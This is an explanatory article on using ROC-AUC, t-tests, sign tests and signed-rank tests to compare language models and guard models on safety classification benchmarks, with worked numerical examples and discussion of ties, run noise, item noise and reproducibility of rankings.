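# Comparing language models by ROC-AUC on safety classification tasks: t-tests, sign tests and the reproducibility of rankings

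## What ROC-AUC measures and what a comparison of models needs

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, usually shortened to ROC-AUC, AUROC or AUC, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a score separates two classes. Radar engineers developed the curve during the Second World War, and radiologists later used it to measure how well readers of medical images tell diseased patients from healthy ones. Machine learning researchers now use the area under the curve to rank classifiers, including language models. In AI safety, an evaluator might give several language models the same harmful and harmless prompts and rank the models by AUC.

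A gap in ROC-AUC between two models can come from a real difference between them, from the particular prompts in the set, or from chance in the models' outputs. In the last two cases, the gap may disappear when somebody repeats the evaluation. Evaluators use statistical tests such as the t-test and the sign test to judge whether chance is a plausible explanation.

### Safety tasks and the scores models give

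Many safety tasks require sorting examples into two classes, such as prompts that ask for help with violence and prompts that do not, safe and unsafe responses, supported statements and hallucinations (statements the model made up), or transcripts with and without deception. Each labelled example is an *item*, and the class the evaluator wants to detect is the positive class. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) recast seven public safety benchmarks as one decision, whether to flag an item, using about 200 items from each benchmark and roughly as many harmful items as harmless ones. It evaluated both general-purpose language models and *guard models*, which classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

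AUC needs a score for every item, and a language model can supply one in several ways. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a small piece of text, so an evaluator can use the probability of the token that stands for "flag". The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence or to rate the item's harmfulness from 0 to 10. Some evaluators use only a yes or no answer. Token probabilities are not always available. OpenAI's interface does not return them for GPT-5.4 mini, so for that model Hu could report only verdicts and stated confidence.

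In work on hallucination, the items to classify are often the model's own answers. The two classes are right and wrong answers, and the score is the model's confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) computes AUC this way.

### From a threshold to an area

A model flags every item that it scores at or above a chosen threshold. The *true positive rate*, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the model flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. In Hu's comparison, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 92% of harmful items and 85% of harmless ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 46% and 10%. These figures describe each model at a single threshold, and a different threshold would change both rates, so they don't show which model ranks the items better.

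The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. For example, a model might give three harmful items scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless items scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Flag items scoring at least | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC of the resulting yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.83 |
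| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Joining the points in the middle columns with straight lines, starting from the corner where both rates are zero, gives an area of 0.83. (The last column matters further on.)

There is an easier way to reach the same number. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area equals the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. One forms every possible pair of a positive and a negative item and gives the pair 1 point if the positive item scores higher, half a point if the two tie and 0 otherwise. The average is the AUC:

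$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{n_{+}\,n_{-}}$$

Here $W$ is the number of pairs in the right order, $T$ is the number of ties, and $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of positive and negative items. The numerator is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians had long used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. The example has nine pairs. The harmful items with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 each rank above all three harmless items, which gives 6 points. The harmful item at 0.4 ranks below the harmless item at 0.6, ties with the one at 0.4 and ranks above the one at 0.1, which adds 1.5. The AUC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83.

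Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives an AUC of 1. The labels for values in between are conventions. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) classifies 0.5 to 0.7 as low to marginal ability and anything above 0.7 as moderate to high.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten does not change it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) can therefore use AUC to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, although the two are on different scales. AUC also does not depend on the proportion of harmful items in the set, because the true and false positive rates are each computed within one class. A drawback is that AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that produce more false alarms than would be acceptable in any deployed filter.

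### Yes/no answers and ties

Applying a threshold of 0.5 reduces each of the six scores to a yes or a no. Two of the three harmful items and one of the three harmless items get a yes. Of the nine pairs of a harmful and a harmless item, four are now in the right order, one is in the wrong order and four tie. With each tie counted as half a correct pair, the AUC falls from 0.83 to 6/9, or 0.67.

That figure is also the model's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on harmful items and its accuracy on harmless ones. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proved that the two are always equal for a yes/no output. If $s$ is the true positive rate and $c$ is the specificity (the share of harmless items that the model lets through), a pair is in the right order with probability $sc$ and tied with probability $s(1-c) + (1-s)c$. Adding half the second probability to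 the first gives $(s+c)/2$.

Every row of the table orders the six items the same way, yet the AUC of the yes/no answers in the last column ranges from 0.50 to 0.83 depending on the cut. Two models that order items identically can therefore receive different AUCs because one answers yes more often. Muschelli regards a yes/no output as a single point on an ROC curve, and would rather compare its sensitivity and specificity with those of another model at that model's best threshold.

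Published rankings of guard models include AUCs computed from binary outputs. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guard models on 79,331 items and reduced each output to safe or unsafe. They report a recall of 0.738 for WildGuard, and their other figures imply a specificity of about 0.668. The average of the two is 0.703, the value in their ROC-AUC column. Qwen Guard ranks first of the 14 by recall but seventh by this AUC, because it also flags close to half of the safe items.

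Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues merged with unsafe. They also published its recall and precision with the label merged into safe, so readers can calculate the AUC both ways. It is about 0.69 when "controversial" counts as unsafe and 0.70 when it counts as safe. If the three labels are kept as an ordered scale, the AUC is about 0.77. With the same outputs, Qwen Guard would then be at the top of the table, above Nemotron Safety at 0.73. That would be unfair to the other models, whose outputs would still have only two levels.

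Ratings on short scales raise a milder version of the same problem. Hanley and McNeil analyzed one reader's five-point ratings of 109 CT images. Of the 2,958 pairs of an abnormal and a normal image, 310 tied, and the AUC was 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same data gave an AUC of 0.911, and they attributed the lower value to the coarseness of the scale.

Language models that state their confidence often use even less of the scale. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values over a dataset of film-review sentences, and that more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95%. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave the maximum confidence so often that AUCs between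 0.527 and 0.683 depended on the remaining 3–13% of responses. An AUC that depends on so few responses can shift considerably when a handful of them change.

Ties can explain much of the difference in AUC between two scoring methods. *B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) used one language model to find another model's mistakes in judging whether a text favours or opposes something. It scored how likely a mistake was in two ways. One combined ratings from 0 to 3 into a risk score with seven levels, and the other used token probabilities, which took about 790 different values over 800 items. On a dataset about COVID-19, the AUC was about 0.095 higher with the probabilities. Between 21% and 24% of pairs tied under the ratings and so earned exactly half credit, while the probabilities ordered 78–80% of those pairs correctly. These pairs account for between two thirds and three quarters of the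 gap.

Finer scores are not better in general, though. The seven-level score did better on the other three datasets, and over all 12 combinations of dataset and model the averages were 0.760 and 0.761. Merdjanovska and colleagues obtained an average AUC of 0.661 from stated confidence and 0.623 from the probability of the answer token. A coarse score can outperform a finer one if it is more informative. It is safer to take the same kind of score from every model. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) does something close to this by sorting continuous scores into five bins before comparing them with confidence stated in words.

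Software packages also differ in how they score ties. Most, including scikit-learn, the usual choice in Python, give ties half credit, which is what breaking them at random would give on average. Muschelli found two commands in the statistics package Stata that returned 0.604 and 0.364 for the same data, because the second gave ties no credit. Breaking ties by the order of items in the file is riskier, because every tie can count as a win if the harmful items come first. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) deals with a confidence score that takes only four values, and avoids this problem in a related measure by averaging over 200 random tie-breaks.

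### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test is used to decide whether to reject a statement called the *null hypothesis*. When two models are compared, this statement is usually that their AUCs are equal; for a single model, it is usually that the AUC is 0.5. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 and call the result significant.

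Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and ten tosses give nine heads. A fair coin gives at least nine heads or at least nine tails in about 2% of such trials, so the p-value is about 0.02. This is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common unfair coins are.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a test at the 0.05 level rejects the hypothesis that it is fair in only about 15% of attempts with ten tosses, but in about 98% with a hundred. A non-significant result from a small evaluation is weak evidence that two models are equal, because the test would probably have missed a difference even if one existed.

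Pairing is the easiest way to gain statistical power. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the unpaired case to two students who sit different years' exams. If one scores 50% and the other 60%, the second may have had easier questions. Giving both students the same exam rules out that explanation. To compare models in this way, the evaluator subtracts model B's score from model A's on the same items, run or dataset and tests the *paired difference*, which cancels out the difficulty that the two models share.

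Wang quantifies this for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, a difference in accuracy must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing helps comparisons of AUC for the same reason, as long as the two models tend to do badly on the same items.

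### Runs, items and datasets

Common tests also assume independent observations, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as one observation (the *unit of analysis*). The pairs in the AUC formula are unsuitable because they share items. The six items above make nine pairs, and a new score for one harmful item would affect the three pairs that include it. Hanley and McNeil point out this dependence, and their standard error for AUC allows for it.

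Two kinds of chance variation affect the choice. A *run* is one complete pass of a model over the items. Language models usually sample their outputs at random, so a second run may give a different AUC, and this variation is called *run noise*. *Item noise* is the variation that comes from having drawn these items and not others. Miller (2024) brought this kind of analysis to language model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Wang built on it to measure run noise and item noise separately, calling them prediction noise and data noise. The total variance of a score is the variance between item samples of its average over runs (item noise) plus the average variance between runs on a fixed sample (run noise).

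"Is A better than B?" can then mean at least three things.

**Is A better on these items?** Only variation between runs matters here, so the unit of analysis is the run. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public, where the only aim is to do well on those questions. If the models always give the same outputs, one run of each is enough. Some evaluations come close to this. Hu had the models choose their most probable answer, repeated 25 combinations of model and benchmark with three random seeds, and found that the standard deviation of the false alarm and miss rates never exceeded 0.012.

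Most evaluators want to know whether A would be better than B on new items of the same kind, and more runs on the old items cannot answer this. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions of which A answers 50 correctly and B answers 52, with no randomness in either model. Every repetition gives B the same two-question lead, but chance in the choice of questions moves a score like A's by about five questions either way, so the unit of analysis has to be the item. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy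 but not in generalized accuracy.

Items that come in groups need more care. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses AUC to study whether models recognise text from particular books, and computes confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recomputing the score. Redrawing whole books gave very wide intervals because there were few books. Redrawing single paragraphs from the pooled books gave much narrower ones, but these understate the uncertainty about books outside the sample, because paragraphs from one book resemble each other. Treating fifty harmful prompts written from one template as independent would make the intervals too narrow for the same reason.

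**Would A be better on new datasets?** A *dataset* is a separate collection of items with its own sources and labelling rules. A claim about safety classification in general covers more than any one dataset, so the unit is now the dataset, however many items each contains. The comparison by Sabbaghan and Caragea shows how easy it is to overcount. Their seven-level score beat token probabilities in nine of 12 settings, but the settings were four datasets crossed with three models, and the three results from each dataset were nearly the same. The differences were −0.095, −0.094 and −0.098 on the COVID-19 data, and 0.049, 0.051 and 0.052 on a dataset of political tweets. They call the count descriptive and do not treat it as a test. Counted by dataset, the score won three times in four. A fair coin tossed 12 times gives a split at least as uneven as nine to three about 15% of the time, while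 four tosses give one at least as uneven as three to one about 63% of the time.

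## The one-sample t-test on AUC scores: what it assumes and what it shows

An evaluator who runs two models several times on the same items ends up with a short list of AUCs for each. The one-sample t-test is a standard way to judge such a list. It compares the average of the values with a fixed reference value and allows for how much the values vary:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - \mu_0}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $n$ values, $\mu_0$ is the reference value, and $s$ is the standard deviation, whose square is the sum of squared deviations from $\bar{x}$ divided by $n-1$. The denominator, $s/\sqrt{n}$, is the *standard error*, which estimates how far the average of $n$ values typically falls from the average of infinitely many such values.

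If the null hypothesis is true and the test's assumptions hold, $t$ follows Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, because $s$ is an estimate and can easily be too small when it is based on only a few values. A standard normal variable falls more than 1.96 from zero 5% of the time, while for $t$ with five values the corresponding threshold is 2.78.

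The test can also be used on a single model, with 0.5 as the reference value, to check whether it separates the classes at all. Suppose a weak model has AUCs of 0.53, 0.49, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.51 over five runs. The average is 0.52 and the standard error is 0.010, so $t$ = 2.0 and $p$ = 0.12. These runs do not rule out the possibility that the model does no better than chance.

The test's other use is to compare two models. The evaluator subtracts model B's AUC from model A's in each run and tests whether the mean difference is 0. This is called the paired t-test, and it is the one-sample test applied to differences. The example below uses invented scores from five runs.

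| Run | A minus B | Deviation from the mean | Squared deviation (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.0034 | 11.56 |
| 2 | 0.008 | −0.0006 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.0064 | 40.96 |
| 4 | −0.002 | −0.0106 | 112.36 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.0014 | 1.96 |
| Sum | 0.043 | 0 | 167.20 |

The mean difference is 0.043/5 = 0.0086. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.0001672/4, or about 0.0065, and dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of about 0.0029. So $t$ = 2.97 with 4 degrees of freedom, and $p$ = 0.041. (The sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference, gives $p$ = 0.375 on the same data.)

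### What a p-value of 0.041 supports

The null hypothesis in the example is that A and B would have the same average AUC if the evaluator kept running them on these items with the same settings. Rejecting it supports only the claim that A scores higher than B on average on these items. B can still score higher in some runs, as it did in run 4. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap is 0.0006 to 0.0166, so the true gap could be close to zero or nearly twice the observed one.

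A second set of five runs could easily fail to reach significance. If the true gap and the run noise equal the estimates above, a repeat has about a 61% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, calculated such probabilities for comparisons over many datasets and for cross-validation, with new data in each replication. He concluded that p-values just below 0.05 are "barely more informative than the flip of a coin". In his example with 44 datasets, an initial p-value of 0.01 meant a replication probability of about 0.75, and he recommends a threshold of 0.003 or lower for a probability of about 0.95. His formulas do not cover repeated runs on fixed items, but there too, when the true effect is close to the significance threshold, whether a repeat is significant depends largely on chance.

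The pairing in the example also needs a justification. Pairing run 1 of A with run 1 of B helps only if those two runs share something that changes from run to run, such as a rewording of the prompt. Item difficulty does not change, because every run uses the same items. If the paired runs share nothing of this kind, the run numbers are arbitrary, and shuffling B's five runs would leave the mean difference at 0.0086 but change $s$ and therefore the p-value. In that case, a two-sample t-test, which does not pair the runs, is the better choice.

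### Runs that share their items

The five runs are usually independent observations for a claim about these items, because the random choices in one run do not affect the next. They are not independent for a claim about new items, because all five runs use the same set. If that set happens to contain many prompts that A handles well, all five differences will be too high.

One can write the difference in run $r$ as

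$$D_r = \delta + g + e_r$$

where $\delta$ is the gap over the whole population of such items, $g$ is the item noise, and $e_r$ is the run noise. The variance of the average over $n$ runs is $\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2/n$. But $g$ shifts all the differences by the same amount and adds nothing to their spread, so $s^2/n$ estimates only the second term. Additional runs shrink that term and leave $\sigma_g^2$ as large as before.

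Suppose that two models are equally good on the population, and that item noise and run noise in the gap have the same standard deviation. A t-test at the 0.05 level would then give a false positive about 32% of the time with five runs and about 65% of the time with twenty. Adding runs therefore makes the error more likely if the evaluator treats them as independent evidence about new items. A test on the individual items allows for $\sigma_g^2$, and a gap of 0.0086 may well not be significant under that test.

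Additional runs also change what a significant result is worth when the claim concerns only the fixed items. Two different models seldom have exactly the same average AUC on a given set, and with enough runs any gap becomes significant. If $s$ stays at 0.0065, as in the example, the smallest average gap that reaches $p$ < 0.05 falls as follows:

| Number of runs | Smallest significant average gap |
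|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0161 |
| 5 | 0.0080 |
| 10 | 0.0046 |
| 20 | 0.0030 |
| 50 | 0.0018 |
| 200 | 0.0009 |

The gap of 0.0086 would have been far from significant with three runs, but with 200 runs even a gap about a tenth of that size would be significant. Both results would be correct for these items, but a reader who sees only "significant" learns more about the number of runs than about the models. The size of the gap and its confidence interval are more useful.

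Nearly deterministic models produce the same effect without many runs. Evaluators often have models choose their most probable answer, as Hu did, and the remaining variation between runs can be tiny. If five differences are 0.0010, 0.0011, 0.0009, 0.0010 and 0.0010, then $s$ is about 0.00007, $t$ is about 32 and $p$ is about 0.000006. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless items there are 10,000 pairs, so a gap of 0.001 is ten pairs, which can come from a single harmful item moving past ten harmless ones. If the outputs do not vary, $s$ is zero and $t$ is undefined, as with Wang's two-question lead, which recurs in every repetition.

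Testing a single model against 0.5 carries the same risk. Suppose a model gives each prompt a fixed score that has nothing to do with harm. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, its AUC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04 across different draws of items, so a value of 0.54 would not be unusual. If its AUC is very close to 0.54 in each of five runs on the same items, the t-test on runs will give a very small p-value, even though the model orders these items slightly better than chance only by accident.

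### Normal differences and the logit transform

With few observations, the test also requires the differences to be roughly normally distributed. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) puts the threshold at about 30 observations. Tests of normality have little power on small samples, so they can't reliably show whether the requirement is met. Demšar describes this problem for comparisons across datasets, but it applies equally to comparisons across runs.

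*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), a framework for large evaluations of language models, uses a similar cutoff. Mitra recommends a paired t-test for continuous, roughly normal measures when there are more than 30 examples, and the rank-based Wilcoxon test when normality is doubtful. The framework checks normality with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which would rarely detect a departure from normality with only five runs. Mitra's observations are items, and AUC is not an average of item scores, so it fits better among the measures the framework lists as complex. For those, Mitra recommends a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two models' labels at random on each item and recomputes the difference.

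In a t-test on five runs, a single outlier can raise the p-value even when it increases the mean difference. If run 3 of the example had given A a lead of 0.060 instead of 0.015, the mean difference would roughly double to 0.0176, but the p-value would rise from 0.041 to 0.18, because the outlier would increase the standard deviation by a larger factor than the mean. Demšar lists this among the weaknesses of the test. In the original data, run 4 accounts for two thirds of the sum of squared deviations.

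Scores near the top of the scale are a predictable source of skew. AUC cannot exceed 1, so a model that averages 0.99 can gain at most 0.01 in a lucky run but can lose several times that in a bad one. Statisticians often deal with bounded scores of this kind by means of the *logit transform*:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{AUC}) = \ln\frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{1-\mathrm{AUC}}$$

The logit of the AUC is the logarithm of the odds that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. It stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so an improvement from 0.80 to 0.81 is 0.06 logits, while an improvement from 0.98 to 0.99 is 0.70. The second improvement halves the share of wrongly ordered pairs, from 2% to 1%, so there is a good case for counting it as larger. Moving about 0.70 logits up or down from an AUC of 0.99 gives 0.995 or 0.98, roughly the lopsided spread one would expect from a model at that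 level.

To use the logit transform, the evaluator converts every AUC to its logit, subtracts B's logit from A's in each run, and tests the differences against 0 as before. The test is then about the average difference in log-odds, which can have the opposite sign from the average difference in AUC when the runs vary a lot. The transform makes little difference for AUCs within a few hundredths of 0.85, because the logit curve is nearly straight there. It fails if any run has an AUC of exactly 1, because the logit is then infinite.

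### Whether the average means anything

A t-test tests a mean, so it is useful only if the mean is meaningful. The mean AUC usually is meaningful over runs on the same items, because all the AUCs measure the same thing, but often not over different datasets. Demšar questions whether gaps of the same size on different datasets are comparable, and notes that the case for comparing them is stronger for related problems, such as databases on one disease from several hospitals.

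His own example compares the AUC of two versions of a decision tree learner, one of them tuned, on 14 datasets. Tuning raised the AUC by 0.0155 on average, and a paired t-test on his figures gives $t$ = 2.85 and $p$ = 0.014. However, half of the total gain comes from two datasets, on which the AUC rose by 0.063 and 0.047. The untuned version did slightly better on two others, and two were ties. Someone who uses the tuned version on one new dataset has about an even chance of a gain much smaller than the average.

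### Classifiers trained in cross-validation

Evaluators also compare classifiers they train themselves, such as fine-tuned guard models or probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. With limited data, they often use *k-fold cross-validation*. They divide the labelled items into $k$ parts and use each part once as the test set, training on the rest. In a resampled design, they draw a new random split into training and test items each time. Both methods produce a list of paired differences, but these violate the t-test's assumption of independence because any two training sets overlap, and in the resampled design the test sets overlap as well.

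In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) measured how much this matters for error rates. He simulated two classifiers with the same overall error rate, each making more errors than the other on a different half of the population. A random sample rarely contains the two halves in equal shares, so one classifier usually has an advantage that recurs in every new split of that sample. The t-test over random splits had by far the highest false positive rate of the five tests he tried, and the rate rose as he added splits, so he concluded that nobody should use it.

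He then tested real learning algorithms, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and weakened the better one on each of three tasks until the two were equally accurate. The t-test over 10-fold cross-validation gave false positives at up to twice the intended rate. It also detected real differences more often than the other tests, so Dietterich thought it acceptable where missing a difference is the worse mistake. For algorithms that are practical to train ten times, he proposed the 5×2 cv test, which repeats twofold cross-validation five times. He used the difference from a single fold as the numerator because he had traced the inflated values of $t$ mainly to poor estimates of the mean.

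Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, argued that besides limiting false positives, a test should give the same verdict on different partitions of the same data. Demšar reports that they found the 5×2 cv test unsatisfactory by that standard and preferred a corrected version of the resampled t-test.

*Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments* (Bouckaert, 2004) defined replicability as the probability that two repetitions of an experiment on the same data, with different random partitions, produce the same outcome. This probability ranges from 50% to 100%. A rank-based test on ordinary cross-validation had 11% false positives and, in its worst setting, an average replicability of 73%. Treating every difference from repeated cross-validation as a separate observation raised false positives to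 55%. Bouckaert got his best results by sorting the differences within each repetition, averaging those of the same rank across repetitions, and applying a t-test to the averages, which gave 4.5% false positives and a replicability of about 91%.

The correction that Bouckaert and Frank preferred comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. Suppose there are $J$ splits, each difference has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two differences have correlation $\rho$. Then

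$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right), \qquad E[s^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The ordinary t-test estimates the variance of the average as $s^2/J$. Dividing the first expression by the second shows that the right multiple of $s^2$ is larger:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) = E[s^2]\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The remaining difficulty is that nobody knows $\rho$. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by assuming that a classifier's error on an item depends on the item and on the size of the training set, but not on which items the training set contains. Two splits are then correlated only because their test sets share items. For random test sets of $n_{\text{test}}$ items out of $n_{\text{test}} + n_{\text{train}}$, the correlation is $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{test}} + n_{\text{train}})$, which makes $\rho/(1-\rho)$ equal to $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$.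 The corrected statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}$$

In 10-fold cross-validation, $1/J$ is 0.1 and $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ is 1/9. The variance factor rises from 0.1 to 0.211, so the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.11}$, or about 1.45. A result of $t$ = 3.0 with 9 degrees of freedom ($p$ = 0.015) becomes $t$ = 2.06 ($p$ = 0.07). As $J$ grows, the variance factor approaches 1/9 instead of zero, so the standard error never falls below a third of $s$ and adding splits can no longer produce significance by itself.

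The derivation assumes random splits. In k-fold cross-validation the test sets do not overlap, so any correlation has to come from the training sets, and the formula is a rule of thumb. Nadeau and Bengio tested it by drawing 300 examples from a letter recognition task 500 times, splitting each sample at random, and comparing two algorithms of equal accuracy. At a nominal level of 10%, they described the uncorrected test's false positive rate as "ridiculously high", while the corrected test's rate was at most barely above 10%. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

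The correction does not apply to a model that the evaluator only prompts, because such a model has no training set drawn from the items and $n_{\text{train}}$ has no meaning. If the evaluator divides the items into ten separate groups and computes the gap between two prompted models in each group, the groups share no training data, and the correction would widen the standard error by 45% unnecessarily. Repeated runs on the same items are correlated because they share every item, but the correction cannot estimate that correlation. Its size depends on the ratio of item noise to run noise, and the correction uses only the training and test sizes.

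### Designs that suit the test

A t-test on runs is appropriate when the evaluator is interested in these particular items, such as a fixed set of prompts that every new version of a filter has to pass, and when the models' outputs vary enough between runs for $s$ to be meaningful. The differences should have no obvious outliers. If the AUCs are close to 1, the evaluator should compare their logits instead.

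For claims about new items of the same kind, an evaluator can divide the items into separate groups, keeping all prompts from one template together, and apply the t-test to the groups' AUC scores. This is valid, but it discards every pair whose harmful and harmless items fall in different groups. Dividing 100 harmful and 100 harmless items into ten equal groups leaves 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, so tests that use the individual items are usually preferable.

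When each dataset counts as one observation, the datasets should come from different people working independently, the gaps should be comparable in size, and there should be enough datasets for the average gap to be roughly normal. Hu's seven benchmarks are far short of the 30 or so that Demšar has in mind, so a test that does not require normal differences is safer.

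## The sign test and the signed-rank test across datasets

The sign test does not need normal differences, because it uses only the direction of each one. To compare two models over several datasets, the evaluator counts the datasets on which model A has the higher AUC. Under the null hypothesis, each model is equally likely to come out ahead on any dataset, so the number of wins $W$ behaves like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a fair coin:

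$$P(W = k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

In the running example, A was ahead in four of five runs. The sign test's null hypothesis treats each run as a fair coin toss, so the 32 possible sequences of wins are equally likely. A wins at least four runs in six of these sequences, and B does in another six, so the sign test gives $p$ = 12/32 = 0.375. The t-test gave $p$ = 0.041 on the same data.

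The two results differ because the t-test also uses the size of each difference. A lost only run 4, by 0.002, and won the other four by about 0.011 on average. The sign test gives that loss the same weight as A's win by 0.015. If B had won run 4 by 0.012 instead, the t-test's p-value would have risen to 0.24, while the sign test's would have stayed at 0.375.

The sign test needs about 57% more observations than the t-test to reach the same power when the differences are normal and there are many observations. It can need fewer than the t-test if large outliers are common.

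### The smallest possible p-value

The most extreme result is a unanimous one. Its probability is $(1/2)^n$ in each direction, so the smallest two-sided p-value is

$$p_{\min} = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^n} = 2^{1-n}$$

With five observations, the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided sign test is 0.0625, so model A cannot reach the 0.05 level even if it wins all five. Six wins out of six give 0.031. With ten observations, nine wins give 0.021 and eight give 0.109, so A needs at least nine.

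Some published critical values are too lenient. Demšar's table for the two-tailed sign test at 0.05 counts five wins out of five as significant because that row lists one-tailed values. Addison-Wesley's textbook table, *Critical Values for the Sign Test*, correctly shows that five observations cannot give a significant result at that level.

The error affects his decision tree example, in which the tuned version won on ten of the 14 datasets, lost on two and tied on two. Demšar splits ties evenly between the two sides, because a tie supports the null hypothesis. That makes 11 wins out of 14, which he calls significant, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. Many textbooks drop ties instead, which leaves ten wins out of 12 and a p-value of 0.039. Since the handling of ties can change whether a result is significant, the evaluator should choose a method before seeing the results. Rounding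 AUCs to two decimals produces more ties, so it is better to compare unrounded values.

### Power with few datasets

Suppose A would beat B on 70% of all datasets of some kind. A sign test on ten of these datasets, drawn at random, would detect the advantage only about 15% of the time, and a test on twenty would detect it about 42% of the time.

| Datasets | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | p-value at that count | Power if A wins on 70% | Power if A wins on 90% |
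|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not possible | – | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 | 12% | 53% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.008 | 6% | 43% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 | 15% | 74% |
| 14 | 12 | 0.013 | 16% | 84% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 42% | 99% |
| 50 | 33 | 0.033 | 78% | over 99% |

The sign test has less power with eight datasets than with six, because significance at the 0.05 level requires a model to win on every dataset in both cases, and winning on eight is harder than winning on six. On Hu's seven safety benchmarks, a model would also have to win on all seven, since six out of seven gives $p$ = 0.125.

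### Ranking the differences

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the sizes of the differences as well as their signs, but does not require the differences to be normally distributed. The evaluator ranks the differences by absolute size, starting with 1 for the smallest, and adds up the ranks separately for A's wins ($R_+$) and losses ($R_-$). If the smaller sum, $T$, is low, one model won on nearly all the datasets with larger differences.

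In the running example, the loss by 0.002 has rank 1, and the wins by 0.008, 0.010, 0.012 and 0.015 have ranks 2 to 5, so $R_+$ = 14 and $R_-$ = 1. If every rank is equally likely to belong to either model, there are again 32 equally likely patterns. Two give $R_-$ of 1 or less, and another two are as extreme in the other direction, so $p$ = 4/32 = 0.125. If B had won run 4 by 0.020, that loss would have had rank 5 and the p-value would have been 0.625.

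In the signed-rank test, a unanimous result is still one of $2^n$ sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is the same as for the sign test, and five observations are again too few to reach significance. The signed-rank test has an advantage with slightly larger samples. With seven datasets, A can lose on one and still reach significance if that difference is among the two smallest. With ten, A can lose on three if those are the three smallest differences ($p$ = 0.027), whereas the sign test gives $p$ = 0.34 for any seven wins in ten.

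For larger $n$, $T$ is approximately normal under the null hypothesis, with mean $n(n+1)/4$ and variance $n(n+1)(2n+1)/24$. In the decision tree example, Demšar obtains rank sums of 93 and 12. The mean of $T$ is 52.5 and its standard deviation is 15.9, so 12 is about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and $p$ is about 0.01.

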